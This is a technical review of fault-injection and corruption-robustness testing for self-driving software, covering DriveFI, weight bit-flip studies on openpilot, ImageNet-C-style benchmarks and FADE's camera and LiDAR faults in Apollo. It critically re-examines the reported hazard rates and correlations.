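The group had built simpler tools before DriveFI. Jha and colleagues used AVFI to test a single neural network that drove a simulated car using one front camera. In *Kayotee*, Jha, Tsai and colleagues (2019) considered such systems too simple to represent a production car and switched to NVIDIA's driving software. Kayotee could flip bits inside the GPU and corrupt the outputs of individual software modules. It also had an early version of DriveFI's safety measure, which flagged a run when the distance to a collision became shorter than the car's stopping distance. The group published the method without numerical results because NVIDIA's data were proprietary.

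DriveFI added the search program and a second driving system, Apollo 3.0, which is open-source software from the Chinese company Baidu. This time the group also published results for NVIDIA's system, DriveAV.

### A measure of the remaining margin

DriveFI needs to know how close the car is to trouble at every moment, even when nothing has gone wrong yet. It uses

**δ = d_safe − d_stop**

Here *d_safe* is the distance the car can travel before it hits something, and *d_stop* is the distance it needs to stop when braking as hard as is comfortable. DriveFI calculates δ ahead and to the side, and treats lane boundaries as objects, so drifting out of the lane also reduces δ. The car is safe while δ is above zero in both directions.

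In Jha and colleagues' example, a car is accelerating on a motorway at 33.5 m/s (about 120 km/h) when a human driver cuts in ahead of it, reducing the margin δ from 20 m to 2 m. At that moment, DriveFI changes the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The car speeds up, δ drops below zero, and braking can no longer prevent a crash.

A rough calculation shows why the moment matters. If we assume comfortable braking is 5 m/s², the car needs 112 m to stop from 33.5 m/s and 114 m from 33.8 m/s, so an extra 0.3 m/s uses up the 2 m margin. Before the other car cut in, the margin was large enough that using it up would have taken almost 3 m/s of extra speed.

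DriveFI's measure leaves out some of the danger because its stopping distance excludes the distance a car covers before its brakes respond, which Kayotee's included. The example assumes 30 decisions a second, and at this speed the car travels 1.1 m between decisions, more than half the remaining margin. The motion model also leaves out skidding, hills and weather.

### Predicting a crash without simulating it

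Simulating every possible fault would take years, so DriveFI first uses a Bayesian network to predict which ones are dangerous. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probability distribution depends on the variables pointing to it. Jha and colleagues took the arrows from the architecture of the driving system. The list of perceived objects influences the planner's raw command, which influences the smoothed command sent to the throttle, which influences the car's speed. They linked three copies of this network to represent three consecutive time steps. Each variable is normally distributed around a weighted sum of its inputs, and the program learns the weights from recorded runs with and without random faults.

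The search starts from a fault-free run in which DriveFI records every variable at every step. For each candidate fault, it sets the affected variable to the corrupted value and cuts the arrows leading into it. Statisticians call this an intervention and write it do(*f*). The planner normally opens the throttle when the road ahead is clear, so without the cut, DriveFI would treat a throttle forced open by a fault as evidence that the road was clear.

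Variables that the fault cannot affect keep their recorded values. The network then predicts the most likely speed, heading and steering angle at the next time step, and DriveFI uses the motion equations to calculate a new stopping distance from these. If δ was positive without the fault and the predicted δ is zero or less, DriveFI adds the fault to the list. Finally, it simulates the listed faults one at a time to determine their actual effects.

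The prediction covers only the next step, about 0.13 seconds at the study's 7.5 steps per second. It is therefore good at finding faults that immediately use up a thin margin, but could miss faults whose effects build up over several seconds. The simulations can reveal false alarms but not missed faults, because nobody simulated the faults that the network did not flag.

### What the search found

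The search covered three urban scenarios in which Apollo drove in the CARLA simulator. Each scenario consisted of 2,400 scenes, one per camera frame. Each of the 41 fault types corrupted one module output for one scene, for example by setting the brake command to its maximum, halving the measured speed or making an obstacle disappear. This gives 41 × 2,400 = 98,400 candidate faults, which would take 615 days to simulate at nine minutes each.

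Those two figures are for one scenario, but the 561 selected faults come from all three. The full list therefore had 295,200 candidates and would have taken about five years to simulate. Jha and colleagues report a 3,690-fold acceleration, which is 615 days divided by four hours. But the four hours cover only the selection, and simulating the selected faults took about 54 hours more. With all three scenarios and the extra simulations included, the method was about 760 times faster than simulating every candidate.

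Of the 561 selected faults, 460 (82%) led to a hazard, meaning the car came within 1 m of an obstacle ahead or left its lane. Jha and colleagues classed 95% of these as accidents involving a pedestrian. The median closest distance to an obstacle was 0.32 m in these runs, compared with 11.19 m in fault-free runs of one scenario.

The dangerous faults clustered in 68 of the 7,200 scenes, about nine seconds of driving. The first scenario had none, because the other vehicles stayed in a different lane. In the other two, the critical scenes occurred mainly when Apollo first registered a pedestrian, when it began to brake, and in bends with no vehicle ahead to follow. Of the selected faults, 24% were in the throttle command and 18% were in the input to the speed and steering controller. The search never selected 56% of the fault types. One of these was a wrong object class from the camera alone.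 Apollo combines the camera's classification with LiDAR data before using it.

### Why the random faults disappeared

The random injections included 2,400 runs in which DriveFI flipped one or two bits in the result of a GPU instruction while DriveAV drove on a motorway. In 1.93% of them, about 46 runs, the flip silently changed a command to the throttle, brakes or steering. In another 7.35%, the software crashed or hung, but the car stayed safe in all 2,400 runs.

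Jha and colleagues propose several reasons for this masking. Production driving systems recompute their decisions 60 to 100 times a second, so a new value soon replaces a wrong one. Filters combine data from several sensors and track objects over time, so a single odd reading matters less. A controller then smooths the commands to prevent sudden changes in the car's motion. Most scenes are also undemanding, so even a wrong command often has no consequences.

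The car can also correct the effects afterwards. In one DriveAV run, the testers corrupted the throttle for 30 consecutive scenes (about four seconds), and the car braked until it had lost the extra speed. In another run, a fault of the same length came too late for the car to stop in time. DriveAV also has a separate network that detects free road, which may explain why deleting an obstacle from DriveAV's list did less harm than it did in Apollo.

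These explanations are plausible, but the experiments do not test them separately. Nobody switched off the filter or slowed the recomputation to see whether hazards increased, and the two systems drove on different roads in different simulators. The evidence is strongest for the importance of the scene, because the same 41 types of fault were harmless in one urban scenario and dangerous in parts of the other two.

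Later work supports the idea that errors are more dangerous when they enter near the end of the processing chain. *VAP* (2024) reports that sensing and perception software tolerates hardware faults better than planning and control software. It recommends hardware protection for planning and control, which need little computation, so protecting them adds little overhead. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) tested bit flips in driving software running on a real embedded computer connected to a simulator. Flips in the control software did the most damage and flips in perception the least. Their main contribution is a language model that writes such tests automatically. The generated tests showed the same order, but this is weak confirmation because they had trained the model with reference runs from the same test bench.

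Completion rates also depended on the manoeuvre. When the modular driving system on that bench lost 10% of its camera frames, it completed 94% of the runs in which it had to follow another vehicle but only 55% of those in which it had to overtake one.

### Two different sets of faults

A fair comparison between random and guided injection would draw both from the same set of faults. DriveFI's main campaigns with brief faults did so only in part:

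| How the faults were chosen | Driving system | What was corrupted | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bit flips | DriveAV | Result of one GPU instruction | 0 of 2,400 |
| Random values | DriveAV and Apollo | Module outputs in one scene | 0 |
| Extreme values in random scenes | DriveAV and Apollo | One module output in one scene | 0 |
| Extreme values chosen by the search | Apollo | One module output in one scene | 460 of 561 |

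Only the last two rows concern the same kind of fault. Apollo received no GPU bit flips because of a software incompatibility, and the search never ran on DriveAV. Faults that lasted for 10 to 100 scenes caused a few hazards, so the 5,000 hazard-free runs can only refer to shorter faults.

The search results show that the difference matters. The 460 confirmed hazards make up 0.16% of the 295,200 candidates. If all 5,000 random injections had come from those candidates, they should have produced about eight hazards, and the chance of seeing none would have been below one in 2,000. Most of the random injections must therefore have been less dangerous than the candidates.

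At most 2,600 of the 5,000 can have been corruptions of module outputs, because the rest were GPU flips. If half of these hit Apollo with extreme values, which is a generous assumption, the testers would expect two hazards and would have about a one-in-eight chance of seeing none, so finding none would not be very surprising. Random injection from the list would on average find one hazard in 640 runs, or four days of simulation, while the guided search found one every eight minutes, including the time for its simulations. This speed is a good reason to use the guided search, but it doesn't mean that random injection finds nothing.

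### What the clean runs can support

The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 3/5,000, or 0.06%, on the share of injections that cause a hazard. This bound applies to the mixture of faults, systems and scenarios that the testers used, which no car will encounter in service. For GPU flips in DriveAV alone, the bound is 3/2,400, or about 0.13%. Only about 46 of those flips changed a driving command, so as many as 6% of command-changing flips could cause a hazard and the tests could still plausibly have found none.

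The bound also depends on the testers' decision not to count crashes and hangs as hazards. They expected a backup system to take over in such cases but did not test it. If the backup failed once in every hundred crashes or hangs, those failures alone would make 0.07% of GPU flips dangerous, which is more than the bound for all 5,000 runs.

Some hazards could not occur in the scenarios. The car never changed lanes and no vehicle followed it, so a fault that caused hard braking could not lead to a rear-end collision. The testers also excluded faults in memory and caches, assuming that error-correcting codes would deal with them.

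### Why 460 hazards give no rate

The 82% is the share of selected faults that proved dangerous. Like any result of guided search, it is not a probability of harm. The 0.16% is closer to what a safety engineer needs, but it is a minimum, because some of the 294,639 unselected faults may also be dangerous. It also gives every type of fault in every scene the same weight.

Real faults do not occur equally often. A bit flip may hardly ever set the throttle to its maximum, while a software error may delete obstacles far more often. If so, the 460 hazards would still be real, but the share of faults that are dangerous in service would be quite different. The number of hazards per hour would also depend on how often the car meets a pedestrian in the way that made these scenes critical. Some later searches, such as one for flight controllers, weight faults by their likelihood.

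The 460 runs support the claim that a single brief fault can cause a hazard in Apollo, at least in simulation. They also show which outputs to protect and which scenes to test again. Jha and colleagues compare their scenes with a fatal Tesla crash in which the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a second vehicle. The Tesla had begun to accelerate and recognised the second vehicle too late. Jha and colleagues attribute the crash to the design of the perception system, so its cause was a functional insufficiency rather than a fault, but a fault that delayed recognition could have the same result.

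A library of critical scenes would therefore also be useful for testing a car without faults. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses a similar method, in which a program looks for near misses in ordinary simulations and slightly alters the situation at those points. Many of the near misses then turned into failures. Other groups have used genetic algorithms to search for dangerous sensor faults.

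### Random flips that did cause hazards

Most of DriveFI's faults lasted only an instant, but a flipped bit in a network's stored weights remains when the system recomputes a decision. In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* (2024), Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues tested weight faults in openpilot and in Learning by Cheating, a research system that drives without supervision and produces five points for the car to follow.

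Before each run, the testers flipped two bits in one weight, and the car then drove a curved road in cloudy weather with the damaged network. They either chose the weight at random or took it from the 500 or 50 most important ones. The importance of a weight was (*g* × *w*)², where *w* is its value and *g* measures how strongly the network's error reacts to a small change in it. The share of runs with each outcome was:

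| Choice of weight | Learning by Cheating: hazard | Openpilot: hazard | Openpilot: accident | Openpilot: control returned to driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 random sites | 5.9% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| Top 500 | 12% | 10.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| Top 50 | 14% | 22.7% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

Random injection found dozens of hazards in each system, although Schmedding and colleagues had argued that 1,000 random injections were unlikely to catch the rare faults that matter. In Learning by Cheating, every one of these hazards ended in an accident. Unlike the DriveFI search, the 1,000 random flips also allow an estimate of the share of flips that cause a hazard. For Learning by Cheating, that share is roughly between 4.4% and 7.4%, provided that all weights and bits are equally likely to be hit and the car drives this one road.

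Openpilot had far fewer accidents than hazards, largely because it can hand control back to the driver, which helps only if the driver reacts in time. Its warnings also became less common as the faults became more dangerous. In 19.8% of the random runs, Openpilot warned that its planner could find no feasible path, compared with only 4% of the runs with the top 50 weights.

The testers also used faults in the important weights as a hard test of Ranger, a protection method that clips a network's intermediate values to the range seen in fault-free runs. In Learning by Cheating, Ranger reduced the accident rate from 100% to zero for one fault in layer 10 and another in layer 30, but the rate stayed at 100% for a fault in layer 37. That close to the output, even a clipped value can differ greatly from the correct one, and no later layers remain to reduce the error.

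### Timing the flip

In their openpilot campaign, Zhao and colleagues chose when to inject faults as well as which bits to flip. The accident rate was 85.5%, compared with zero for random flips, a contrast similar to DriveFI's. The study also tested the two choices separately and found that they were not equally important.

With the selected bits, 80.5% of runs ended in an accident even when the moment was random, so choosing the moment added only five percentage points. With random bits, choosing the moment did not change the number of accidents. One likely reason is that a damaged weight stays damaged until a dangerous situation arises, whereas DriveFI's single-scene faults had to coincide with one. The testers also drew the random moments only from a period when the car was moving fast and the gap was short.

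The comparison of bits was also uneven, because the testers flipped only sign bits in the most important weights and in the random runs, while the search could also choose exponent bits, which can do far more damage. The restriction to sign bits may explain why flips in the top 50 weights left hazards at the fault-free level in this study, although Schmedding and colleagues had seen hazards in 22.7% of runs with the same ranking method. The two studies also differed in their scenarios and in when the fault began, so sign bits may not fully explain the difference.

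The headline claim that the new method finds 29.56 times as many critical faults as the best alternative has the same problem. The figure matches the sum of the new method's two hazard percentages (42.25% and 76%) divided by the sum for the best alternative (3% and 1%). A run with both kinds of hazard therefore counts twice, and the 1% is no higher than the rate of lane departures without any fault.

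Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on openpilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. In two scenarios with 20 runs each, the selected flips caused a collision with the vehicle ahead in 27.5% of runs. The search for dangerous bits therefore works on more than one version, but this test included no random flips for comparison.

The 2024 study compares random and guided injection more fairly, because the testers flipped two bits in both cases and changed only how they chose the weight. Guided injection into the top 50 weights produced 2.4 times as many hazards as random injection in Learning by Cheating and nearly nine times as many in openpilot. However, only the random results can be used to calculate a hazard rate.

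## Corrupted-image benchmarks: noise, blur and weather applied to test sets

Fog can mislead a driving system even when its weights and chips are intact. The easiest way to look for such weaknesses is to add noise, blur or artificial weather to ordinary test pictures by computer and count how many more mistakes a network makes. The pictures are already labelled, and testers can try dozens of disturbances without waiting for bad weather. The results are useful for comparing networks, but researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether they also predict performance on real pictures. The answer so far depends heavily on the type of corruption.

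### ImageNet-C and its score

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which set the pattern for these benchmarks. It applies 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness) and four digital effects such as pixelation. Each type has five severity levels, which gives 75 altered copies of the test set. In the terms of an injection campaign, the fault model is a corruption type and a level, and the unaltered images serve as the fault-free run. A network passes on an image if its label is correct, whereas the bit-flip campaigns compared each label with the fault-free label.

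Some corruptions do more damage than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For one corruption type *c*, the corruption error is

**CE_c = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)**

where *E* is the error rate of the tested network at each severity level and *A* is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values.

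In an invented example, AlexNet mislabels 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of pictures at five increasing levels of artificial fog, and a newer network mislabels 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80%. These rates sum to 350 and 260, so the newer network's corruption error is 260/350, or 74%. On clear pictures, the newer network mislabels, say, 23.9% and AlexNet 43.5%. Fog therefore raises the newer network's error rate by 28.1 percentage points on average, and AlexNet's by 26.5. The ratio of these increases, 28.1/26.5, is the relative corruption error, 106%. The newer network is more accurate in fog, although fog raises its error rate slightly more.

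The real figures for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, are close to those in the example. It has the same clean error rate, an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that the newer networks were mostly just more accurate. Larger networks did better on both measures. ResNeXt-101, for example, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

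### What the average hides

ResNet-50's corruption errors range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur, a spread that is lost when they are averaged into the mCE. *The Many Faces of Robustness* by Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) reports a more serious case, a network trained on pictures with small, deliberately misleading changes (adversarial training). Its mCE was 94%, slightly better than AlexNet's 100%, but its corruption error in fog was 118%, meaning it made 18% more mistakes than AlexNet, a network from 2012. Good results on pixelated and compressed pictures, which would not help a driver in fog, made up for this in the average.

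Driving benchmarks also use this kind of score. *RoboBEV* (2023) tests detectors that combine views from several cameras into a map of the surrounding objects as seen from above. Its test set, nuScenes-C, is a corrupted version of nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. Besides an mCE, *RoboBEV* reports a mean resilience rate, the share of its clean score that a detector keeps under corruption, averaged over three severity levels and all corruption types. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists eight types, including darkness, fog, snow, dead cameras and lost frames. Averaging can obscure a large loss under one of them, since a detector that keeps 90% of its score under seven types and 18% in fog has the same mean resilience rate as one that keeps 81% under all eight.

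A second benchmark, also called nuScenes-C, has 20 corruption types for cameras and LiDAR. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports results on it for a detector of the same name that combines both sensors. The metric is mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a detector finds objects without raising false alarms. MambaFusion scored 7.2 points higher than an older detector, BEVFusion. Against a stronger rival, RoboFusion, its reported average advantage in bad weather is 0.5 points. It led by 1.7 points in rain and 0.8 in strong sunlight, but trailed by 0.5 in fog and 1.9 in snow. These four figures average almost zero, and it is unclear why the reported average is 0.5. Snow degrades the camera and the LiDAR together, so the detector has no good sensor to fall back on. The results therefore have different implications for buyers in snowy and sunny climates.

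Testing one sensor at a time would miss this problem, so *MSC-Bench* (2025) uses 16 combinations of corruptions that affect the camera, the LiDAR or both. It reports substantial losses for six object detectors and four networks that draw road maps. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) found that every detector it tested lost more accuracy from corrupted LiDAR data than from corrupted camera images, and took this as a sign that LiDAR matters more. That may be right, but the comparison depends on how strong the testers made each corruption, and "high" LiDAR snow and "high" camera snow may not represent the same snowfall.

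### Do synthetic scores carry over to real pictures?

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) doubted that robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to natural variation in images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, they evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, including the ImageNet-C corruptions. The natural ones used unmodified pictures, such as neighbouring video frames or ImageNetV2, a new test set that some of the team had earlier helped collect by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

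Networks that do well on the old test set also do well on the new one, and among networks without special training the relation is almost perfect. A raw comparison would therefore mostly measure general accuracy. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues calculated effective robustness:

**effective robustness = accuracy on the new pictures − accuracy expected from the score on the old ones**

If ordinary networks that score 80% on the old test set typically score 69% on the new one, a network that scores 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of two points. The correlation between effective robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. Training against corruptions hardly helped on ImageNetV2. Training on far more data sometimes did, but in the best case it only reduced the drop in accuracy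 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

Hendrycks and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with different pictures. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs of ImageNet objects from Flickr and compared error rates on these with those on ImageNet-C's four artificial blurs. The first row below is an ordinary ResNet-50, and the other rows show the same design with different training. AugMix overlays several altered copies of a training picture, and DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network.

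| Training | Error, artificial blur | Error, real blur | Share of the gain that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% | – |
| Ten times more labelled data | 59% | 54.8% | 65% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% | 39% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% | 45% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% | 35% |

The networks rank in much the same order in both columns, and Hendrycks and colleagues called the result a resounding validation of synthetic benchmarks. General accuracy can't explain the similar ranking, because the last network is slightly worse than the ordinary one on clean pictures. The last column, calculated from their error rates, is less encouraging, because a gain of 20 points on artificial blur shrank to seven on real blur. Extra data produced a smaller gain, but it carried over better than the gains from altered training pictures. With only 1,000 photographs, however, each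 error rate is uncertain by about three points.

Results on other data sets limit the claim. AugMix and DeepAugment together reduced the error rate on paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects from 63.9% to 53.2%, but they made almost no difference when the location changed. A network trained to recognise types of shop in North American street images had an error rate of 27.2% on North American images and 56.7% on French ones. AugMix reduced the French figure only to 55.4%.

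The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, so there is no particular reason to expect training on noise and blur to help with it. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite evidence that much of the drop on ImageNetV2 comes from how its makers selected the pictures. Taori and colleagues found the same benefit from DeepAugment and AugMix on the renditions, and said that individual corruptions might still predict individual natural changes. They rejected only the use of an average over many corruptions as a general measure of robustness. The present evidence supports them on that point, and it also supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that performance on artificial blur gives some indication of performance on real blur.

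### Real fog, snow and night

For a car, the comparison that matters is between artificial weather and the real thing. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made it in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They used networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. All had trained on Cityscapes, a set of street pictures. The team tested them on Cityscapes pictures with the ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of real street pictures taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. They then calculated how closely the two scores agreed across networks:

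| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers need not photograph real bad weather. The remaining rows make that conclusion hard to accept for driving. Artificial snow works well even though it looks wrong to people. Artificial fog explains only about 12% of the variation in results on real fog, less than artificial frost does. One likely reason is that ImageNet-C's fog is a random cloud pattern laid over the picture, while real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The poor match for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. The 15 corruption types do not include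 rain, and ACDC has no images taken through worn or scratched lenses.

The high average correlation also has the weakness that Taori and colleagues pointed out. It compares raw scores, so a network that is better at street scenes in general will do well on both sets and raise the correlation. Even a perfect correlation would only mean that the networks rank in the same order. If every network lost twice as much accuracy in real snow as in artificial snow, the correlation could still be 1. A ranking is enough for a developer choosing between two networks, but a safety case needs the actual error rate.

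### Training for the test

A developer can improve an ImageNet-C score by training on pictures with the same corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged this from the start because it would make networks look more robust than they are. Later developers usually left the exact test corruptions out of their training, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that leaving them out is not enough. Overlaying several shifted copies of a picture, for instance, produces an effect very like motion blur. Networks trained on such pictures did better on motion blur even though their training had not included it.

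The group measured this similarity with a neural network that converts each alteration into a list of numbers, so that alterations with similar effects lie close together. They trained networks with 512 different combinations of alterations and recorded how close the nearest training alteration came to each test corruption. For 12 of 15 corruption types, a shorter distance clearly went with a lower error rate. A few close examples were enough in one experiment, where networks trained on a mixture of impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels) and motion blur kept a low error rate on impulse noise until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero.

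To find out how much of the progress was general, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that were least like those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severity so that an ordinary network found the new set about as hard as the old one, and fixed the selection method before looking at any specially trained network. The error rates were:

| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
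|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training pictures, did as well as AugMix on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions it lost nearly all of its advantage over ordinary training, while AugMix kept more than half. Robust networks that rely mainly on other methods, such as more data or a different design, showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions were not simply harder. The new average is also sensitive to the choice of corruptions. Without two of the ten, Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment (which learns its alterations automatically) would have been within 0.2 points of ordinary training.

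Training on corrupted images is sensible if they resemble what the car will encounter, and developers of flight controllers similarly randomise faults and wind in training. However, the score is then no longer evidence about other disturbances. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting the corruptions into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing, as researchers already do with images. The four spare corruptions that come with ImageNet-C are too similar to the main 15 to serve this purpose. Developers can also train on a held-out set once it is published, so an assessor would need to keep some corruptions private and ask for a full list of the alterations used in training. Even then, a held-out set can't replace real weather. Mintun and colleagues' new corruptions include checkerboards and sparkles, which help show when a model was trained on too narrow a range of corruptions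 but are rare on roads.

### What severity 3 would have to mean

Agnihotri and colleagues used severity 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong for street scenes. Choosing a level by its effect on networks is a reasonable way to separate good networks from bad ones, but the level does not correspond to anything in a weather report. The fog levels in the camera version of nuScenes-C are "thickness" values of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, also without a unit. The levels for dead cameras are better because they are numbers of cameras (two, four or five), and a manufacturer can count dead cameras and estimate how often they fail. Subtler sensor damage needs a closer check, and a later campaign on Baidu's Apollo compares such corruption patterns with models of sensor faults.

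Fog can have a proper unit as well. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how researchers made Foggy Cityscapes by adding fog to street pictures with the Koschmieder model, in which an object's contrast fades with distance:

**remaining contrast = e^(−βd)**

Here *d* is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. Visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, is about 3/β. At a visibility of 100 m, β is 0.03 per metre and a pedestrian 30 m away keeps 41% of her contrast, compared with 17% at a visibility of 50 m. Testers who set fog levels this way can report results by visibility, and engineers can look up how often each visibility occurs.

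The unit alone doesn't make the fog realistic, because real fog also scatters headlights and wets the lens. *FogDrive* (2026) provides simulated camera and LiDAR data at three calibrated fog densities, but advises users to check any result against real measurements before applying it to real fog. *CrowdCC* (2026), which covers crowd counting, requires its rain and snow levels to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather pictures on selected measures of appearance. *CrowdCC* acknowledges that this shows the pictures look right in some respects, but not whether networks rank the same way in real weather.

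Real pictures with known visibility are scarce. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes DENSE, a dataset from more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe that includes fog with a visibility of 20 to 100 m. Another set, Foggy Driving, has 101 pictures. Even if a network made no mistakes on them, its failure rate on such pictures could still be up to 3% by the 3/*n* rule.

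A safety claim also needs the frequency of each level. Hendrycks and Dietterich actually included this in their definition of corruption robustness, which is a network's average accuracy when corruptions occur as often as in the real world. The mCE drops that condition and gives all 15 types and all five levels fixed weights. How much this matters is easy to see with invented numbers:

| Visibility | Share of driving time | Pedestrians missed |
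|---|---|---|
| 200 to 1,000 m | 3% | 5% |
| 100 to 200 m | 0.9% | 20% |
| Below 100 m | 0.1% | 60% |

Averaging the three levels equally gives a miss rate of 28%. Weighting them by driving time gives about 10%, a better estimate for this car on these roads. But the weighted average obscures the result in dense fog even more than the equal average does. If the manufacturer excludes fog with visibility below 100 m from the operating conditions, the weighted average only falls to 8.5%, although the car no longer drives in the conditions where it misses most pedestrians. A safety case should therefore give the result for each level along with the average.

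In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) point out that ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, requires test data to approximate the real world but gives little practical guidance on collecting them. Software can suggest conditions that the data don't yet cover, but some may be unlikely combinations, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so Sahu and Carlan would filter the suggestions by how likely they are in real life. They also want tests that find as many weaknesses as possible. Images chosen for that purpose, like those from any guided search, don't give a failure rate for the road.

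Even a well-calibrated miss rate per image does not give a rate of hazards per hour, which also depends on how long misses last. DriveFI's brief faults were mostly gone by the next image, but fog affects every image, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may well miss her in the next thirty. A benchmark of single images can't show whether it does.

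## FADE: camera and LiDAR faults in Baidu Apollo, repeated on a real vehicle

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces FADE, a method that corrupts camera and LiDAR data while Baidu's Apollo drives a simulated car, to test how well one sensor makes up for faults in the other. LiDAR faults led to violations in far more scenarios than camera faults did. The researchers then restaged some of the simulated violations in 250 tests with a real vehicle, and about three quarters of them occurred again. This is good evidence that such faults can cause violations in a real car. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous each fault is, because a car that stops safely short of its destination counts as a violation, and because FADE searches for harmful versions of a fault without considering how often they occur.

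### Fault models from a list of parts

FADE's fault models come from a failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list a device's parts, ask how each could fail and trace the consequences. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, did this for a vehicle camera, which they divided into lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor. FADE builds on their analysis, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026).

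FADE has 16 fault models for the camera and eight for the LiDAR. Tian and colleagues call a fault active if the sensor itself is damaged, for example when gravel cracks the lens or a bumpy road shakes the LiDAR out of position. Passive faults come from outside the sensor, such as mud on the lens or headlight glare. Most passive faults are therefore disturbances. Possenti and colleagues assign the two groups to different safety standards, ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for conditions that a working sensor can't handle.

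The model for raindrops on the lens draws slanted streaks over the picture and changes the brightness of each pixel:

**I_r = (1 − L) · I_e + L · (t · I_e + (1 − t) · N)**

Here *I_e* is the pixel's original brightness and *I_r* its brightness in the rain. *L* is 1 under a streak and 0 elsewhere, so pixels outside the streaks don't change. The streaks vary in length and angle. Under a streak, the transparency *t* is the fraction of the original brightness that remains, and random noise *N* makes up the rest. With an original brightness of 200, a transparency of 0.7 and a noise value of 10, the result is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 10 = 143. The noise averages zero, so a streak usually darkens the picture. A real drop also bends light and can put a patch of bright sky in the middle of the road, which the noise imitates only roughly.

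The model of a deflected LiDAR rotates all measured points by two tilt angles. A tilt of 2° raises or lowers a point 50 m ahead by about 1.7 m, more than the height of most cars.

The long list of faults leaves out dead pixels and uncorrected chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that a lens produces around objects. Ceccarelli and Secci had tested six object detectors on corrupted street pictures and found these fringes very damaging. The score of one detector, FastBox, dropped from 87% to between 1% and 23%, depending on the strength of the fringes.

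### Comparing each run with a fault-free run

For each fault, FADE generates 100 scenarios on motorways, city streets and junctions, using data on how people drive. The other road users must start within range of the car's sensors, share a stretch of road with it and move realistically. Apollo first drives each scenario without a fault. If it commits a violation, FADE discards the scenario, since a violation in the run with the fault might have nothing to do with the fault.

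In the remaining scenarios, FADE injects four random versions of the fault, then searches for better ones with a genetic algorithm. Each version is a set of parameter values, such as the angle and transparency of the rain streaks. The algorithm keeps the four best versions, mixes their values, changes some at random and tests the resulting versions. It stops when the best four stay the same for three generations.

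FADE selects the best versions using two measures. One is the added risk, the drop in the shortest estimated time to a collision. If that time is four seconds for the healthy car and 1.5 seconds for the faulty car, the added risk is 2.5 seconds. The other is the deviation, the distance between the two cars' positions, added up over all time steps.

A version of the fault causes a violation if the car does any of the following, provided that the fault-free car did none of them:

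- collides with something
- blocks or interrupts another road user
- speeds or runs a red light
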